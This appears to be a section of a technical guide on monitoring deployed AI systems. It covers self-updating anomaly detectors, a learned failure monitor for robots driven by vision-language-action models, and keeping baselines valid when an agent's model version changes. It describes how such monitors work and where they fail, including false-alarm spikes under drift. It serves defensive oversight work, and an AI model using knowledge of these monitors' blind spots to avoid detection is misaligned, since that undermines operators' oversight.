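A person could confirm that a change is harmless before the detector learns from it. This takes reviewers' time, and the detector raises false alarms in the meantime. Even a perfect reviewer doesn't guarantee a better detector, according to *When Normal-Only Updates Are Not Enough* (Mao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). The paper compared an autoencoder that never changed with one that learned from points it classified as normal, and with one that simulated perfect review by learning only from points labelled as normal in the dataset.

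They ran this comparison 180 times, once for each combination of nine datasets, four training settings and five random starting points. They measured detection by the area under the precision–recall curve, which summarises precision across all levels of recall. Learning from the detector's own selection clearly improved detection in only 27 cases. Learning from the perfect selection did so in another 63, and in the remaining 90 neither did. With the perfect selection, the area rose by an average of 45 percentage points on one dataset and fell by about nine on another, which contains movement data from people with Parkinson's disease.

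The updates always reduced the reconstruction error on healthy data, which was the aim of the training. But a network that gets better at reconstructing healthy data may also get better at reconstructing faults, which makes the two harder to tell apart. Detection got worse in 75 of the 180 cases. The exact shares are uncertain because there were only nine datasets. The 95% interval for the share of cases in which neither kind of update helped is 19% to 81%.

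The results apply to networks that detect anomalies by reconstruction error. A baseline made of a median and a spread is easier to update safely, but an operator who retrains any detector should still test the new one on saved examples of past failures before switching to it.

### A robot monitor that learns from outcomes

If the operator finds out whether each run succeeded, a monitor can learn from failures as well as healthy behaviour. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues, 2026) describes such a monitor for robots controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. A small neural network calculates a risk score from the model's activations each time the model outputs its next movements. The monitor raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold.

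After release, the monitor keeps most of this network fixed and refits only the weights $\theta$ of its last layer. After run $e$, it chooses the weights that minimise

$$\sum_{k\le e}\frac{\rho^{\,e-k}}{n_k}\sum_{c\in k}\bigl(y_k-\theta^{\top}z_c\bigr)^2+a\,\|\theta-\bar\theta\|^2,$$

apart from a small stabilising term. Here $y_k$ is 1 if run $k$ failed and 0 if it succeeded, $n_k$ is the number of scores in the run, and $z_c$ is the input to the last layer at score $c$. The factor $\rho$, slightly below 1, gradually reduces the influence of old runs. The final term keeps the weights close to their original values $\bar\theta$ until enough outcomes have arrived.

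The threshold $\tau$ has its own rule. After each successful run with a highest score of $M$, it changes to

$$\tau+\eta\,\bigl(\mathbf 1[M>\tau]-\alpha\bigr),$$

where $\alpha$ is now the target false-alarm rate and $\mathbf 1[M>\tau]$ is 1 if the run raised an alarm and 0 otherwise. With $\alpha=0.1$ and $\eta=0.05$, a false alarm raises the threshold by 0.045 and a success without an alarm lowers it by 0.005. These changes balance when one success in ten raises an alarm.

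The threshold stays the same after failed runs. When Jadhav and colleagues also updated it after failed runs, correct alarms raised it. In one set of tasks, false alarms fell from 8.2% to 0.5%, but the share of failures detected fell from 94% to 29%.

The researchers tested the monitor on six sets of simulated tasks, one of which they had used to design it. They changed the lighting, the objects, the camera position or the robot's condition, and gave the monitor no signal of the change. The overall false-alarm rate was between 0.082 and 0.089, close to the target of 0.1, but it rose to between 0.19 and 0.37 when the lighting and the objects changed together. Between 45% and 78% of runs failed under this double change, which left few successful runs for correcting the threshold. Under the same change, a monitor with fixed weights and the same threshold rule had a rate of 0.14 to 0.28, so learning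 made false alarms more common.

Such a stretch can still occur under the method's mathematical guarantee, which keeps the average false-alarm rate over $N$ successes within $21/N$ of the target, or about two percentage points after 1,000 successes. The limit applies to the whole history, not to each new condition.

Refitting the last layer improved the AUROC by 0.02 to 0.05 on four of the five test sets and made no clear difference on the fifth. A monitor that started again from recent runs whenever a drift test fired did worse on all six sets than one with fixed weights. A reset discards knowledge that may still be useful under the new conditions.

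The test on real robots used 434 recorded runs of four models. Partway through each sequence, the task or the model version changed without notice. After the change, the average AUROC was 0.656 for the learning monitor and 0.536 for the fixed one. A monitor that the researchers reset at exactly the right moment reached 0.613. In the first ten runs after a change, both the learning and fixed monitors scored 0.53. By runs 21 to 30, the learning monitor had reached 0.71 and the fixed one was at 0.51.

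These results show only how well the monitor ranks runs, because the test could not measure a realistic false-alarm rate. The researchers had only five runs with which to set the first threshold. The chance that a new healthy run scores above all of $n$ earlier ones is $1/(n+1)$, so a false-alarm target of 10% requires at least nine healthy runs. The researchers set the target at 50% instead and reported no false-alarm rate. They also tested the monitor on replayed recordings, so nobody has yet shown that it works on a live robot.

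The learning monitor also did worse than the fixed one before the switch, when nothing had changed. Its AUROC on the real runs was 0.56, compared with 0.62 for the fixed one. Learning also requires a correct label for each run. The AUROC fell by 0.06 when the researchers hid half of the real outcomes, and by about 0.04 when they reversed a fifth of them. The shop would have trouble providing these labels, since it seldom learns whether a customer's problem was solved.

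### When normal changes overnight

Methods that update the picture of normal behaviour gradually are a poor match for AI agents, whose behaviour can change abruptly in a single release. According to Anthropic's *Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code* (2026), Opus 4.7 calls tools less often than its predecessor, Opus 4.6, reasons more, and hands less work to subagents. Its answers are shorter for simple questions and longer for open-ended ones. Anthropic also raised the default reasoning level, and the new default applied automatically to users who had never chosen a setting.

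The unit of measurement, the token, also changed. In *Claude Token Counter, now with model comparisons*, the software developer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's estimate that the same text takes 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens on Opus 4.7. At the top of that range, the shop's typical answer would grow from 310 to about 419 tokens with the same wording, an increase of more than five spreads. Counting characters instead avoids this false alarm.

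An operator can't rely on release notes to predict the new baseline. The guide describes Opus 4.7 as less wordy by default than its predecessor. In the same month, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* said it tends to be quite verbose by comparison. Both may be true for different tasks, so the operator would have to measure its own traffic.

A new prompt or tool can have a similar effect. If the shop adds a tool that finds an order and its refund status in one call, steps per task might fall from 4.0 to 3.2, which is 3.2 spreads below the median. There is also no history for judging the new tool's error share.

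Some changes may come unannounced. In a small manual test, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports that a database function passed every check with Claude Sonnet 4 one day and failed a security check the next. The paper suggests that a hidden change in the provider's infrastructure was the cause. A single case is weak evidence, though, because a language model can give different answers to the same request by chance.

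The shop should therefore store the model version, prompt version and list of tools with every record, and keep a separate baseline for each combination. A baseline built on one model can fail badly on another. Dubey's monitor flagged 75% of healthy runs after such a change of model. The drawback is that each separate baseline starts with no data.

### The first days after a change

The rule that required nine successful robot runs also determines the minimum time needed to build a new baseline. A false-alarm rate of 1% requires at least 99 healthy windows, and a rate of 0.1% requires at least 999. With hourly windows, collecting them takes about four days for the 1% rate and six weeks for the 0.1% rate, even if all the windows are comparable.

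*Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes the strictest approach, which is to suspend an agent whenever its model version changes, delete the old baseline, and build a new one in a validation test before restarting the agent. This prevents comparisons with an outdated baseline, but the service is unavailable during the test. Test requests may also differ from what customers ask, so the new baseline could be wrong from the start.

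A less disruptive method is to replay saved requests through both versions. *RADE* (2026) proposes measuring the share of requests $x$ that lead to a different type of outcome:

$$D=P\bigl[g_{\text{old}}(x)\ne g_{\text{new}}(x)\bigr],$$

where $g$ is the type of outcome, such as an answer, a refusal or a hand-over to a person. If 40 of 500 requests change, $D$ is 8%, and a reviewer can read those 40. The shop should also run the old version twice, to find out how many outcomes change by chance. This measure misses changes within an outcome type, so a refund of $46 instead of $64 would not count as a difference.

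The shop can then release the new version to a random 10% of requests and compare it with the old one over the same hours. Both versions receive requests from the same mix of customers, so a sales campaign or a busy Monday affects them equally. After one day, the new version has handled 2,880 requests and the old one 25,920. If the number of steps per task has a standard deviation of three, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 0.06 steps, so a change of 0.2 steps stands out. After its quality problems in spring 2026, Anthropic said it would use gradual releases and longer trial periods for any change that might make its models less capable. One of its faulty prompt changes had passed several weeks of internal testing, and a 3% drop showed up only in a later, broader set of tests.

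The shop can set the first live threshold using the median from the new version and the spread from the old one. If hourly values are independent, 24 hours of data determine the median to within about a quarter of the spread. The old spread may be wrong for the new version, so these limits should be provisional and have an end date. Checks that need no baseline, such as recomputing a refund or looking for an empty reply, work from the first request. Before the shop accepts the new median, someone should read a random sample of the runs behind it, because a fault introduced by the release will be present in all 24 hours.
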